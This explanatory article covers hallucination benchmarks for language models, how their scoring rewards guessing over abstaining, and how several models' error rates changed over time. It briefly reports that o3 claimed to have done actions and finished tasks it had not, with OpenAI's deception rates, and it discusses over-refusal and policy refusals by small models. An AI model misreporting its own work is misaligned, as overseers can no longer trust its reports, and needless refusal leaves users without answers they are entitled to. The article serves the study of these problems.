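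The test detected no clear improvement in newer models over older ones of the same size. The estimated improvement was 0.13 percentage points a month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33. Over the same period, developers made small models much better at reasoning. A small model from 2026 may therefore solve problems that a much larger one from 2023 could not, yet still recall fewer obscure facts. The number of false statements it makes about those facts depends on whether it guesses or declines to answer.

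Li's scores don't measure guessing, because wrong answers carry no penalty. Li warns that refusals can hide tens of percentage points of knowledge in models with heavy safety training, so their scores are only a lower limit on their knowledge. If a new version declines more often, its score can fall even though no knowledge has been lost.

The same problem affects comparisons between developers. Li noticed that, as of April 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised researchers and computer systems that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 hesitated over, and that GPT-5.5 recognised more than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. That order could reflect knowledge, caution or both. Telling them apart would require making the cautious models guess and checking how many guesses were right.

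### Partial knowledge as a source of falsehoods

Larger models can also state new falsehoods because they have learned a little about more subjects. For about three years, Li asked successive models about Hackergame, a Chinese university's hacking competition whose challenges have unusual titles. In May 2024, GPT-4o had learned that the competition existed but made up the names of its challenges. A model with no information about Hackergame would have had less to embellish. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed 19 real titles from the 2023 event.

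Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *KGHaluBench*, separate these two levels of knowledge. Their benchmark picks a person, place, company or other subject from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, and asks for an overview of about 200 words that includes three particular details. For the actor Robin Williams, these might be his occupation, place of birth and children. The program then marks each response in stages:

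1. It checks whether the model declined or said that it didn't recognise the subject.
2. It compares the response with a reference description, to see whether the model is writing about the right thing.
3. If so, it checks the three details one by one.

A failure at the second stage counts towards a "breadth of knowledge" hallucination rate, and a failure at the third counts towards a "depth of knowledge" rate. Robertson and colleagues tested 25 models of different sizes this way. Separate rates help in comparing them because a larger model may recognise more subjects and so reach the third stage more often, where it can get details wrong. A single hallucination rate would combine those added errors with the benefit of recognising more subjects.

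The scoring itself favours answering. A response can earn up to three points, one for each correct detail, and an abstention earns one. A model that recognises the subject and is likely to get two details right and one wrong therefore scores higher by answering, even though the reader gets a falsehood. The third stage also counts omitted details as incorrect, so the depth rate may include omissions. The automatic judgments agreed with human ones only 79% of the time at the second stage and 88% at the third, so small differences between models aren't reliable.

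### Similar sizes, opposite habits

Open models of similar size can differ widely in how often they abstain, so parameter count does little to determine this behavior. *Know2Guess* (2026) mixes questions a model should be able to answer with questions on which it should abstain. Meta's Llama-3-8B abstained on only 11% of the questions where it should have. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B abstained on all of them, but it also abstained on 36% of the questions it should have answered.

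Qwen3.5-9B, a later and slightly larger model, abstained on 92% of the questions where it should have and on only 6% of the others. It had the best overall reliability score in the test, though it got just 48% of the answerable questions right. Between these two generations, most of the unnecessary caution disappeared while unwarranted answers increased somewhat, a much better tradeoff than Zhou and colleagues found in models up to 2023.

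A high abstention rate isn't always a sign of good judgment. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a much smaller model, responded to 67% of the questions in *Know2Guess* with what the graders classified as a policy refusal, the reply assistants learn to give to forbidden requests. Such a model gives few false answers, but a user can learn almost nothing from its refusals about which questions it could answer correctly.

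## The rise in false answers from o1 to o3 and o4-mini

In April 2025, OpenAI released two reasoning models, o3 and the smaller o4-mini, that stated more falsehoods about people than their predecessor, o1. The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025), a report on the models' safety tests, lists hallucination rates of 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini on OpenAI's own test, compared with 16% for o1.

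But o3 also gave more correct answers than o1. Like the larger models in Zhou and colleagues' study, it declined fewer questions.

### SimpleQA and PersonQA

Wei and colleagues designed SimpleQA to be hard for OpenAI's models. Each question had to have a single answer that wouldn't change over time, and its writer had to link to a web page that supported the answer. One question asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). Each question's writer also looked at four responses from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep the question only if at least one was wrong. A second person then answered the question independently, and OpenAI dropped it if the two answers differed.

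This filter still lets through many questions that the models could often answer. If a model gets a question right 90% of the time, the chance of at least one mistake in four independent attempts is $1-0.9^4$, or 34%. If it is right half the time, the chance is 94%. But the filter removes most of the easy questions, so error rates on SimpleQA probably overstate how often a model is wrong in ordinary use and are more useful for comparing models.

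A third person answered 1,000 of the finished questions as a check. Wei and colleagues estimate from the disagreements that about 3% of the questions are faulty, for example because they are ambiguous or reputable sources conflict.

We know much less about PersonQA, which OpenAI describes as a set of questions and publicly available facts about people. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, noted that OpenAI didn't seem to have shared any further details, and doubted that the o3 result deserved dozens of headlines. Without the questions, outsiders can't tell how obscure the people are or how many of the reference answers are wrong.

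### What OpenAI reported

The February 2025 figures in the table come from the GPT-4.5 system card (OpenAI, 2025) and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5*. The April figures come from OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 aren't reasoning models.

| Model | PersonQA accuracy | PersonQA hallucination rate | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (February) | 28% | 52% | 38.2% | 61.8% |
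| o1 (February) | 55% | 20% | 47% | 44% |
| GPT-4.5 (February) | 78% | 19% | 62.5% | 37.1% |
| o1 (April) | 47% | 16% | 47% | 44% |
| o3 (April) | 59% | 33% | 49% | 51% |
| o4-mini (April) | 36% | 48% | 20% | 79% |

The two sets of PersonQA results for o1 differ by up to 8 points. OpenAI says it tests the latest versions of older models, so their scores can change from one system card to the next. Comparisons within a single card are therefore safer.

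OpenAI doesn't state the denominator of its hallucination rate. It is probably all the questions asked, in which case the hallucination rate is the same as the error rate. When Kalai and colleagues reuse SimpleQA figures from a later OpenAI system card, they list the hallucination rates as error rates, and the error, accuracy and abstention rates add up to 100%. If PersonQA works the same way, the April results break down as follows.

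| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Error rate among attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% |

For every 100 questions, o3 answered 29 more than o1, getting 12 more right and 17 more wrong. If o3 did as well as o1 on the questions o1 answered, it got about 41% of the additional ones right.

The conclusion would be the same if OpenAI had counted only the questions each model tried to answer. o1 would then have declined 44% of the questions and answered 9% wrongly, while o3 would have declined 12% and answered 29% wrongly.

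o4-mini tried to answer more questions than o1 but got fewer right, so it must also have known less about the people in the test. GPT-4.5 shows how much knowledge can help. Its February error rate was almost the same as o1's, but it declined only about 3% of the questions, while o1 declined about 25%.

On SimpleQA, the change from o1 to o3 was smaller because o1 already answered about 91% of the questions. o3 answered nearly all of them, and its error rate was 7 points higher. On both tests, o3 was still wrong less often than GPT-4o.

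### Possible causes of the increase

OpenAI suggests that o3 makes more claims, and so produces more accurate claims and more inaccurate ones. On questions with one short answer, the model probably makes more claims mostly because it declines less often. A longer response also has more chances to contradict the reference answer. But this describes the change in behavior, not its cause, which OpenAI concedes would take more research to find.

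One possible cause is reinforcement learning that rewards only a correct final answer. Under such a reward, a lucky guess scores as well as knowing the answer, and "I don't know" scores nothing. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) warns that models can learn to be overconfident in this way, even when their reasoning indicates uncertainty. However, OpenAI also trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning. The reward can explain the increase only if OpenAI used more of this training for o3 or gave less credit for declining to answer, and it hasn't published enough detail to tell whether it did either.

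o3's false claims about its own actions are further evidence that training encouraged bluffing. In April 2025, the research group Transluce reported that o3 invented actions it had not taken. OpenAI later acknowledged that o3 sometimes claimed to have completed tasks when it hadn't. A gap in the model's knowledge of obscure facts can't explain this kind of falsehood.

OpenAI tried to correct the problem in GPT-5 by giving the model tasks it couldn't complete and rewarding it for admitting that it couldn't. It then compared the reasoning version, gpt-5-thinking, with o3. The first three rows show the share of responses that OpenAI classified as deceptive, meaning they misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions. The last row shows how often the models abstained when they should have on AbstentionBench, a public set of unanswerable or badly posed questions.

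| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Web browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about images, with the images removed | 87% | 9% |
| AbstentionBench (higher is better) | 44% | 53% |

The drop in the first three rows suggests that changing the reward can greatly reduce bluffing, although OpenAI also changed much else between the two models. OpenAI had also trained GPT-5 on the kinds of situation those rows test, including broken tools and missing images. GPT-5 improved by only 9 points on AbstentionBench, so its honesty may not carry over well to other kinds of question.

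OpenAI expected o4-mini to do badly on PersonQA because small models know less about the world. This explains its low accuracy, but not why it answered instead of declining. In 2024, Wei and colleagues found that o1-mini, an earlier small reasoning model, got only 8% of SimpleQA questions right but declined to answer 28.5% of them. o4-mini declined about 1% of them.

### How right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

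Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist after post-training because benchmarks create a similar incentive, since most popular ones also give no credit for declining to answer. The argument applies even to models that search the web, because a search sometimes fails to find the answer.

The proposed penalty of $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer makes guessing worthwhile only when the model's confidence is above the target $t$. For a target of 75%, the penalty is $0.75/0.25$, or 3 points. The paper gives 2, which appears to be a mistake. A model that is 80% likely to be right expects $0.8-0.2\times3=0.2$ points, so it should answer. At 60%, it expects $0.6-0.4\times3=-0.6$ points and should decline.

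The next table shows the April PersonQA scores with the penalty applied, in points per 100 questions, again assuming that OpenAI's hallucination rates are shares of all questions.

| Confidence target | Penalty for a wrong answer | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 47 | 59 | 36 |
| 50% | 1 | 31 | 26 | −12 |
| 75% | 3 | −1 | −40 | −108 |

o3 has the highest score when errors cost nothing. o1 overtakes it once the target exceeds about 41%, which is the estimated accuracy of o3's additional answers. At a target of 75%, a program that declined every question would beat all three.

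The comparison is slightly unfair because the models weren't told of any penalty for wrong answers. With a warning, o3 might have declined more often. For this reason, Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state a confidence target in each question. They call a model behaviorally calibrated if, at each target, it answers only when its chance of being right meets that target. Researchers can test this without asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage, by raising the target and checking whether it makes fewer errors.

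Wei and colleagues had already suggested a penalty for wrong answers in 2024, but SimpleQA's main score doesn't include one. It is an F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempted answers that are correct. For $n$ questions with $c$ correct answers and $i$ incorrect ones,

$$F=\frac{2c}{n+c+i}.$$

If a model has an F-score of $F$, answering one more question raises its expected score whenever its chance $q$ of being right is greater than $F/2$. So a model with an F-score of 52% benefits from any guess with more than a 26% chance of being right. The F-score discourages wild guesses but still rewards many answers that are more likely wrong than right.

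### Objections to the grading argument

The mathematics is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show that grading caused the increase in false answers from o1 to o3. Right-or-wrong benchmarks were already common when OpenAI developed o1, so the incentive they create can't by itself explain why o3 declined to answer less often.

The incentive also affects all developers, yet their models decline questions at very different rates. In 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku declined 75% of SimpleQA's questions, while OpenAI's GPT-4o mini declined 1%. Kalai and colleagues examined how benchmarks score answers, but their evidence doesn't show how much those scores influence how companies train models.

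OpenAI's next small model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, is another difficulty for the argument. Kalai and colleagues compare it with o4-mini on SimpleQA in a post about the paper.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

For every 100 questions, the newer model declined 51 more than o4-mini, giving 2 fewer correct answers and 49 fewer wrong ones. If the two models did equally well on the questions both answered, o4-mini was right on only about 4% of the questions that it alone answered. Small reasoning models can therefore identify many of the questions they would almost certainly get wrong.

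Kalai and colleagues use this comparison to show that accuracy can be misleading, since it puts o4-mini slightly ahead. But the comparison also weakens the claim in their abstract that hallucination "can only be addressed" by changing how existing benchmarks score answers. OpenAI cut errors by almost two-thirds while most popular benchmarks still rewarded guessing. Benchmarks may still discourage other developers from doing the same, although accuracy on SimpleQA fell by only two points.

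Penalties would also magnify the effect of mistakes in a benchmark's answer key. When the key is wrong, a model that gives the true answer loses the point it deserved and also receives the penalty, for a total loss of $1/(1-t)$ points. At a target of 90%, this is 10 points. If 3% of the reference answers were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score 70 out of 100, compared with 97 without penalties.

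Kalai and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. Their categories of right, wrong and "I don't know" don't distinguish small mistakes from serious ones, and they leave out useful responses such as hedging or asking for clarification. The best penalty would depend on the harm a mistake does, which varies with the user and the task. They also concede that penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, and that the US SAT and several Indian entrance exams have done it. They add the stated confidence target and propose building it into the main benchmarks instead of creating more hallucination tests.

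### GPT-5 and SimpleQA Verified

GPT-5's larger reasoning model improved on its predecessor much less than the smaller one did. On SimpleQA without web access, OpenAI reported that gpt-5-thinking got 55% right and 40% wrong, compared with 54% and 46% for o3. The error rate fell mainly because gpt-5-thinking declined about 5% of questions, while o3 declined almost none. OpenAI reported much larger improvements in long answers.

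Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) at Google then built *SimpleQA Verified*, a cleaner version of SimpleQA with 1,000 of the original 4,326 questions. They allowed only one question per source page and removed near-duplicates, which were common. For example, 119 questions were about when Colombian municipalities were founded. They also removed questions whose source sites restrict AI companies' use of their content, balanced the topics and types of answer, and checked for conflicting sources. For many numerical questions, they set a range of acceptable answers.

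These corrections made the test easier, so Haas and colleagues made it harder again by removing questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all got right. When choosing between similar questions, they preferred ones that all three models had got wrong. This selection disadvantages GPT-4o in particular, whose F-score was 3.5 points lower on the revised test than on the original SimpleQA.

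The table shows some of their results from September 2025. Every model answered without web search, which would have made the test almost trivial. The error rate is the share of questions attempted minus the share answered correctly.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 43.6% | 1.1% | 55.6 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 43.7% | 5.4% | 52.3 |
| o3 | 51.6% | 47.7% | 0.7% | 51.9 |
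| GPT-4.1 | 39.8% | 59.5% | 0.7% | 39.9 |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 62.6% | 3.0% | 34.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32.7% | 63.7% | 3.6% | 33.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 16.3% | 64.5% | 28.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 17.3% | 23.1% | 59.6% | 24.6 |
| o4-mini | 23.0% | 73.5% | 3.5% | 23.4 |

The results for the two small OpenAI models confirm that GPT-5 mini made far fewer errors than o4-mini because it declined to answer much more often. But this caution lowered its accuracy more here than on the original test, to almost 6 points below o4-mini's.

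Claude Opus 4 had the lowest error rate in the table, but its F-score was about half of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Its low accuracy may partly reflect caution.

### Was the increase specific to reasoning models?

OpenAI's first reasoning models were wrong less often on SimpleQA than its ordinary chat models from the same year, so the evidence doesn't suggest that reasoning training always leads to more false answers. In 2024, Wei and colleagues found that o1-preview was wrong on 48% of the questions, compared with 61% for GPT-4o. Among the small models, o1-mini was wrong on 63% and GPT-4o mini on 90.5%.

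Reasoning doesn't guarantee fewer errors. On SimpleQA Verified, DeepSeek-R1's error rate was slightly higher than GPT-4o's. Zeng and colleagues found that reasoning models replied "I don't know" to factual questions much less often, so training models to reason may well encourage guessing. The difference between o4-mini and GPT-5 mini shows that developers can counteract this effect.

Among OpenAI's small reasoning models, the increase on SimpleQA came before the two April releases, with o3-mini, which OpenAI (2025) released in January. According to OpenAI, o3-mini got 15% right on SimpleQA and had a hallucination rate of 80.3%, about the same as o4-mini's. Its hallucination rate on PersonQA was only 14.8%, slightly lower than o1's, so the increase on that benchmark came with o4-mini.

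The most likely explanation is that OpenAI's training choices in early 2025 made several models guess more often, with effects that varied by type of question. Separating the effect of reasoning training from other changes would require testing the same model before and after that training, as OpenAI did for GPT-4's post-training. OpenAI hasn't published such a comparison for o3.

Error rates can also rise in a routine update. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares two versions of GPT-5, gpt-5-aug-15 and gpt-5-oct-3. On SimpleQA, accuracy fell from 46% to 44% and the hallucination rate rose from 49% to 52%.

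## Knowledge and guessing on AA-Omniscience since November 2025

OpenAI's October update to GPT-5 changed its error rate on SimpleQA by 3 points. Some new releases have differed much more from their predecessors on AA-Omniscience. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 51% for OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra and 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, although Astra's accuracy was only 4 points higher.

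The Omniscience hallucination rate is how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than declining or giving a partly correct one, when it fails to give the right answer. The rate was about 90% for GPT-5.6 Sol and about 50% for Astra.

### Writing and marking 6,000 questions

AA-Omniscience covers six fields: business; law; health; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues chose them because they account for 44% of US wages, people increasingly use language models in them, and factual errors matter there.

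A program built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from sources such as official documentation, then revised or discarded the unsuitable ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the program narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It discarded a question about the date of the last change to the Python 3.13 documentation because the question tests memory of a web page rather than knowledge of programming.

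People reviewed the results, but unlike Wei and colleagues with SimpleQA, Jackson and colleagues don't estimate how many reference answers are wrong. They acknowledge that GPT-5's wording might favour OpenAI's models, and that many of the sources come from English-speaking countries. They also tried the questions on models from several companies to make sure they were hard. This may slightly favour later models, because the questions weren't chosen to be hard for them.

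The models answer from memory, without web search or documents. The prompt instructs them to give only the answer and to make it clear if they don't know or need more context or tools. A second language model then marks each response.

The marking can be strict. One example given to the marking model is a question about which version of NumPy, a Python library, introduced a certain feature. The reference answer is 1.5.0, and "1.5" counts as incorrect. Many programmers would accept "1.5", so a few of the "hallucinations" may be differences in format.

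### Results at launch

Of the first 36 models tested, only three gave more correct answers than incorrect ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came first with an Omniscience Index of 4.8, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and xAI's Grok 4.

GPT-5 and Grok 4 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81% and Grok 4's was 64%. Out of 100 questions, each would get 39 right, but GPT-5 would get about 49 wrong and Grok 4 about 39. Claude Opus 4.1's accuracy was slightly lower, at 36%, but it ranked first overall because its hallucination rate was only 48%.

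Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 26%. But it got 16% of the questions right and about 22% wrong, so its index was below zero. Jackson and colleagues suggest that such a model could work well with a search tool, because it often recognises when it needs to look something up.

Among open-weight models, accuracy rose with parameter count, as in Li's larger study, but the hallucination rate didn't consistently fall. In their launch article, Jackson and colleagues note that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored better on the index than larger versions of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, because its hallucination rate was only 51%. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B V2 also beat some models of similar or greater size.

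Scores on general tests of ability didn't reliably predict performance on AA-Omniscience. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b did well on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of tests in areas such as coding and science, but poorly on AA-Omniscience because it guessed so often. The best model varied by subject. Claude Opus 4.1 led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and in science.

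### How the developers' results changed

The table covers results on the original 6,000 questions (version 1) from November 2025 to September 2026. The last column is the hallucination rate multiplied by the share of questions the model didn't get right.

| Model | Date of result | Accuracy | Omniscience hallucination rate | Wrong answers, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | November 2025 | 39% | 81% | 49% |
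| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | up to 39% | below 65% | below 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | September 2026 | 57–61% | 92% | 36–40% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 61–65% | 51% | 18–20% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | about 53% | 88% | about 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | November 2025 | 36% | 48% | 31% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 67% | about 73% | about 24% |

Some of these figures are estimated from other published results. GPT-5.1, for example, had an index above zero, so it gave more right answers than wrong ones, and its accuracy was no higher than GPT-5's. Its hallucination rate was therefore below about 65%.

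GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy was between 57% and 61%, a range inferred from the results of the models released before and after it. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard, at 57%. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026) reports that Sol was slightly more accurate than GPT-5.5 and had a higher hallucination rate. Astra's accuracy was 4 points above Sol's but no higher than 65%, which was the third-best result on the leaderboard in early September.

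The hallucination rate of OpenAI's models fell from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, rose to 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol, and then dropped by 41 points with Astra.

According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, Gemini 3 Pro took first place in November 2025 with an index of 13, mainly because its accuracy was 14 points higher than Grok 4's. But when it didn't know an answer, it usually guessed instead of declining. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning* gives its hallucination rate as 88%, compared with 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

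xAI went the other way early in 2026. Its Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate on the April leaderboard, at 17%, far below Grok 4's 64% five months earlier.

Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's most accurate model, guessed more than the cautious Claude models that had topped the first results. In September it had an accuracy of 67% and an index of 43. Subtracting the index from the accuracy shows that it answered about 24% of all questions wrongly, or about 73% of those it didn't get right. Artificial Analysis ran Fable 5.1 with another model as a fallback, so some of these answers may have come from the other model.

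Differences of a few points between dates don't mean much. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on the Jackson and colleagues leaderboard was 56% in March 2026, about 3 points above its launch result, while its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 55%. Artificial Analysis has also replaced the grading model more than once. The changes in the hallucination rates of OpenAI's and xAI's models are much too large for this to explain.

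### A higher hallucination rate with fewer false answers

GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher hallucination rate than GPT-5 and still gave fewer wrong answers. If $A$ is accuracy and $H$ is the Omniscience hallucination rate, the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly is

$$H(1-A).$$

GPT-5 gave wrong answers to $0.81 \times 0.61$, or 49%, of all questions. GPT-5.6 Sol, with an accuracy of 59%, gave wrong answers to $0.92 \times 0.41$, or 38%, even though its hallucination rate was 11 points higher.

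The error rate among attempts fell even more. Excluding partly correct answers, GPT-5 was wrong on about 56% of the questions it tried to answer and GPT-5.6 Sol on about 39%. Given the same hard questions, the newer model would have produced fewer false answers, and each of its answers would have been more trustworthy. However, it behaved worse than GPT-5 on questions it couldn't answer.

Even that conclusion needs care, because the hallucination rate can rise even if the only change is that a model learns new facts. In this invented example, a model learns the answers to 15 questions it used to decline.

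| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Omniscience hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40 | 40 | 20 | 67% |
| Later | 55 | 40 | 5 | 89% |

The later model gives no additional wrong answers, but its hallucination rate is 22 points higher. The rate stays the same only if the model learns the answers to the same proportion of the questions it used to get wrong as of the questions it used to decline.

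GPT-5.6 Sol's high rate probably has more to do with a greater readiness to guess than with new knowledge. GPT-5 declined or gave a partly correct answer to about 12% of the questions, and Sol to about 3%, a fall of roughly three-quarters, while wrong answers fell by less than a quarter. New knowledge alone would explain this only if OpenAI's models had learned mostly the facts that GPT-5 declined to give. But a model usually declines when it knows least, so those should be among the last facts it learns.

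The Omniscience Index avoids this problem, since new correct answers can only raise it. But models with similar scores can still behave very differently. In early September, GPT-6 Astra led with 44 at its "high" reasoning setting, one point ahead of Fable 5.1. If Astra's hallucination rate at that setting was close to the 51% that Artificial Analysis reported at maximum effort, it got about 63% of the questions right and 19% wrong, compared with 67% and 24% for Fable 5.1. A user who can easily check answers might prefer Fable because it gets more questions right, while Astra's lower share of wrong answers might matter more to other users.

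A model that knows little can still get a very low hallucination rate by declining to answer. The lowest rate on the September leaderboard was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B. Models that small recall few obscure facts, so it must have declined almost every question.

### Version 1.1 and the standings in November 2026

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the question set with a new one of 3,000 questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, corrected ambiguous or faulty ones, and added new ones. Scores from the two versions aren't comparable. The topics and formulas are the same, although the index is now called the Net Score.

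The table below shows the leading results on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* at the start of November, along with estimates based on them. All four models ran at a high or maximum reasoning setting.

| Model | Net Score | Accuracy | Omniscience hallucination rate | Wrong answers, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 | about 59% | 11% | about 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48 | up to 66% | up to 57% | up to 19% |
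| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 68% | about 69% | about 22% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | up to 46 | up to 49% | 4% | under 5% |

Gemini 4 Carbon's Net Score and hallucination rate imply an accuracy of 59%. It answered 11% of the remaining 41% of questions wrong, so its Net Score is 59 minus about 5. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate but wasn't among the top three on Net Score. It gave so few wrong answers that an accuracy above about 49% would have put it in the top three, so it must have declined or only partly answered at least about half the questions.

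Carbon won by a clear margin even though Fable 5.1 got about 9 more questions per 100 right, because Fable also gave about 17 more wrong answers per 100. Google's lead now has nearly the opposite explanation from a year earlier, when Gemini 3 Pro came first through greater knowledge despite its guessing.

Artificial Analysis has published some of the new questions and compared results on the public and private ones. Across 86 models, the correlation was 0.991 and the average difference was 0.2 points. Developers had little chance to train on the public questions before this comparison, so the result mostly shows that those questions are representative. If a later model does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, that would suggest it was trained on the public ones.

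### Did benchmark scores encourage the guessing?

GPT-6 Astra shows that a developer can greatly reduce guessing without losing correct answers. Astra declined or partly answered about 18% of the version 1 questions, compared with 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, yet it answered 4 more questions in every 100 correctly. If Sol had declined another 15 questions in every 100 at random, it would have lost about 9 correct answers. Some of Astra's additional correct answers came from new knowledge, but most of the questions it declined were probably ones it would have got wrong.

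Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess because popular benchmarks reward guessing. AA-Omniscience allows a rough test of this claim because Artificial Analysis added it to the Intelligence Index in January 2026. Only five models scored above zero on it at that time, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*.

Accuracy on AA-Omniscience now counts for 10% of the Intelligence Index, and one minus the hallucination rate counts for 5%. Between June and August 2026, the weights were 8% and 4%. Accuracy has twice the weight in both cases, but a wrong guess still lowers the index score by raising the hallucination rate. This effect is large for a model that already gets most questions right, because the rate's denominator, the number of questions not answered correctly, is small.

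Suppose a model considers answering one more question instead of declining it, and has a chance $q$ of being right. Answering raises its expected Intelligence Index only if

$$q > \frac{1}{2(1-A) + (1-H)}.$$

For GPT-5, the threshold is about 71%, well above the 50% at which guessing starts to raise the expected score on the Omniscience Index. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the formula gives more than 100%, so answering a question it would otherwise have declined would have slightly lowered its score, even if the answer was certain to be correct. That is a fault in the index, but it also means that Sol had nothing to gain there from answering so many questions.

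Sol may have lost first place because of its guessing. In July it scored 59 on the Intelligence Index, one point behind Claude Fable 5. With a hallucination rate of 51% instead of 92%, it would have gained $0.04 \times 41$, or about 1.6 points, if its accuracy had stayed the same. Artificial Analysis had tested the model for OpenAI before release, so OpenAI probably knew about the high rate.

This weakens the idea that developers simply train their models to maximise benchmark scores. Most other benchmarks still gave no credit for declining to answer, and training aimed at those could have encouraged Sol to guess on AA-Omniscience too. But OpenAI may have had other reasons to want an assistant that answers, such as users' dislike of refusals, or it may not have managed to reduce the guessing in time for the July release. We can't determine from the scores which explanation is right.

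These results show that the companies made different choices while facing the same public benchmarks. Claude models were among the most cautious in late 2025, as they had been on SimpleQA a year earlier, but by April 2026 a Grok model was more cautious than any of them. By November 2026, Google's models had the two lowest hallucination rates on the leaderboard. A developer's reputation for caution or guessing is therefore a poor guide to how its next model will behave.

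### Web search and hedged answers

A high hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience may overstate the risk in everyday use. Many assistants can search the web, and a developer could reasonably train a model to look up obscure facts instead of refusing to answer. The test doesn't allow searching, but it counts a reply that the model needs tools as declining to answer, so a model with good judgment about when to search shouldn't lose points.

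Jackson and colleagues also argue that a model with search still needs its own knowledge to decide what to search for. Their example is a question about MCP, which in software usually means Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. A model unfamiliar with the term might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and base its answer on irrelevant pages. Such a model needs to recognize that its interpretation is a guess, and AA-Omniscience measures something close to that ability.

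The treatment of hedged answers is harder to defend. In one marking example, the question is who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy. The model responds that it doesn't know, then suggests Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is correct, but the response counts as not attempted, as it would if both names were wrong.

A tentative suggestion like this could help a user, but it scores no higher than "I don't know". If the model drops the hedge and writes only "Alvin Goldman", it gets the full penalty, even though the prompt calls for just the answer. Some of the variation between models may therefore come from how they interpret the prompt. One model may treat the request for just the answer as an instruction to give its best guess, while another may give more weight to the warning that follows.

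The prompt also omits the size of the penalty, so a model has no basis for deciding whether to answer when its confidence is 40% or 60%. Putting a confidence target in each question, as Kalai and colleagues propose, would remove this ambiguity. Jackson and colleagues have suggested reducing the penalty to half a point in a future version, which would make a guess worthwhile whenever its chance of being right is above one in three. Models could take this new threshold into account only if the prompt included the new penalty.

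## Factual precision of long answers, from FActScore to GPT-6 Astra

Each question in SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience has one short answer. A biography or a page of advice can contain dozens of claims, and a model often gets some right and others wrong. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies mixed supported and unsupported information, so even grading each sentence as right or wrong would often be too coarse.

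FActScore splits each answer into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information. A grader checks every statement against a chosen source. The score, called factual precision, is the share of statements that the source supports.

### Scoring a biography claim by claim

Here is a biography of an invented botanist: "Clara Brandl (1871–1940) was an Austrian botanist and teacher. She was born in Graz, studied in Vienna and described three species of moss. She later wrote a textbook, which won a state prize."

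It makes ten claims: her years of birth and death, her nationality, two occupations, her birthplace, where she studied, the mosses, the textbook and the prize. Suppose an encyclopedia article says she studied in Prague and doesn't mention a textbook. The article supports seven of the ten claims, for a score of 70%. If the grader marked whole sentences, only the first would pass, and the score would be 33%.

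The textbook might still be real, because the score measures only whether a particular source supports a claim. Min and colleagues assume that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because these come reasonably close to meeting those assumptions. Equal importance would be hard to defend for medical advice, where a wrong dose would count no more than a wrong publication year.

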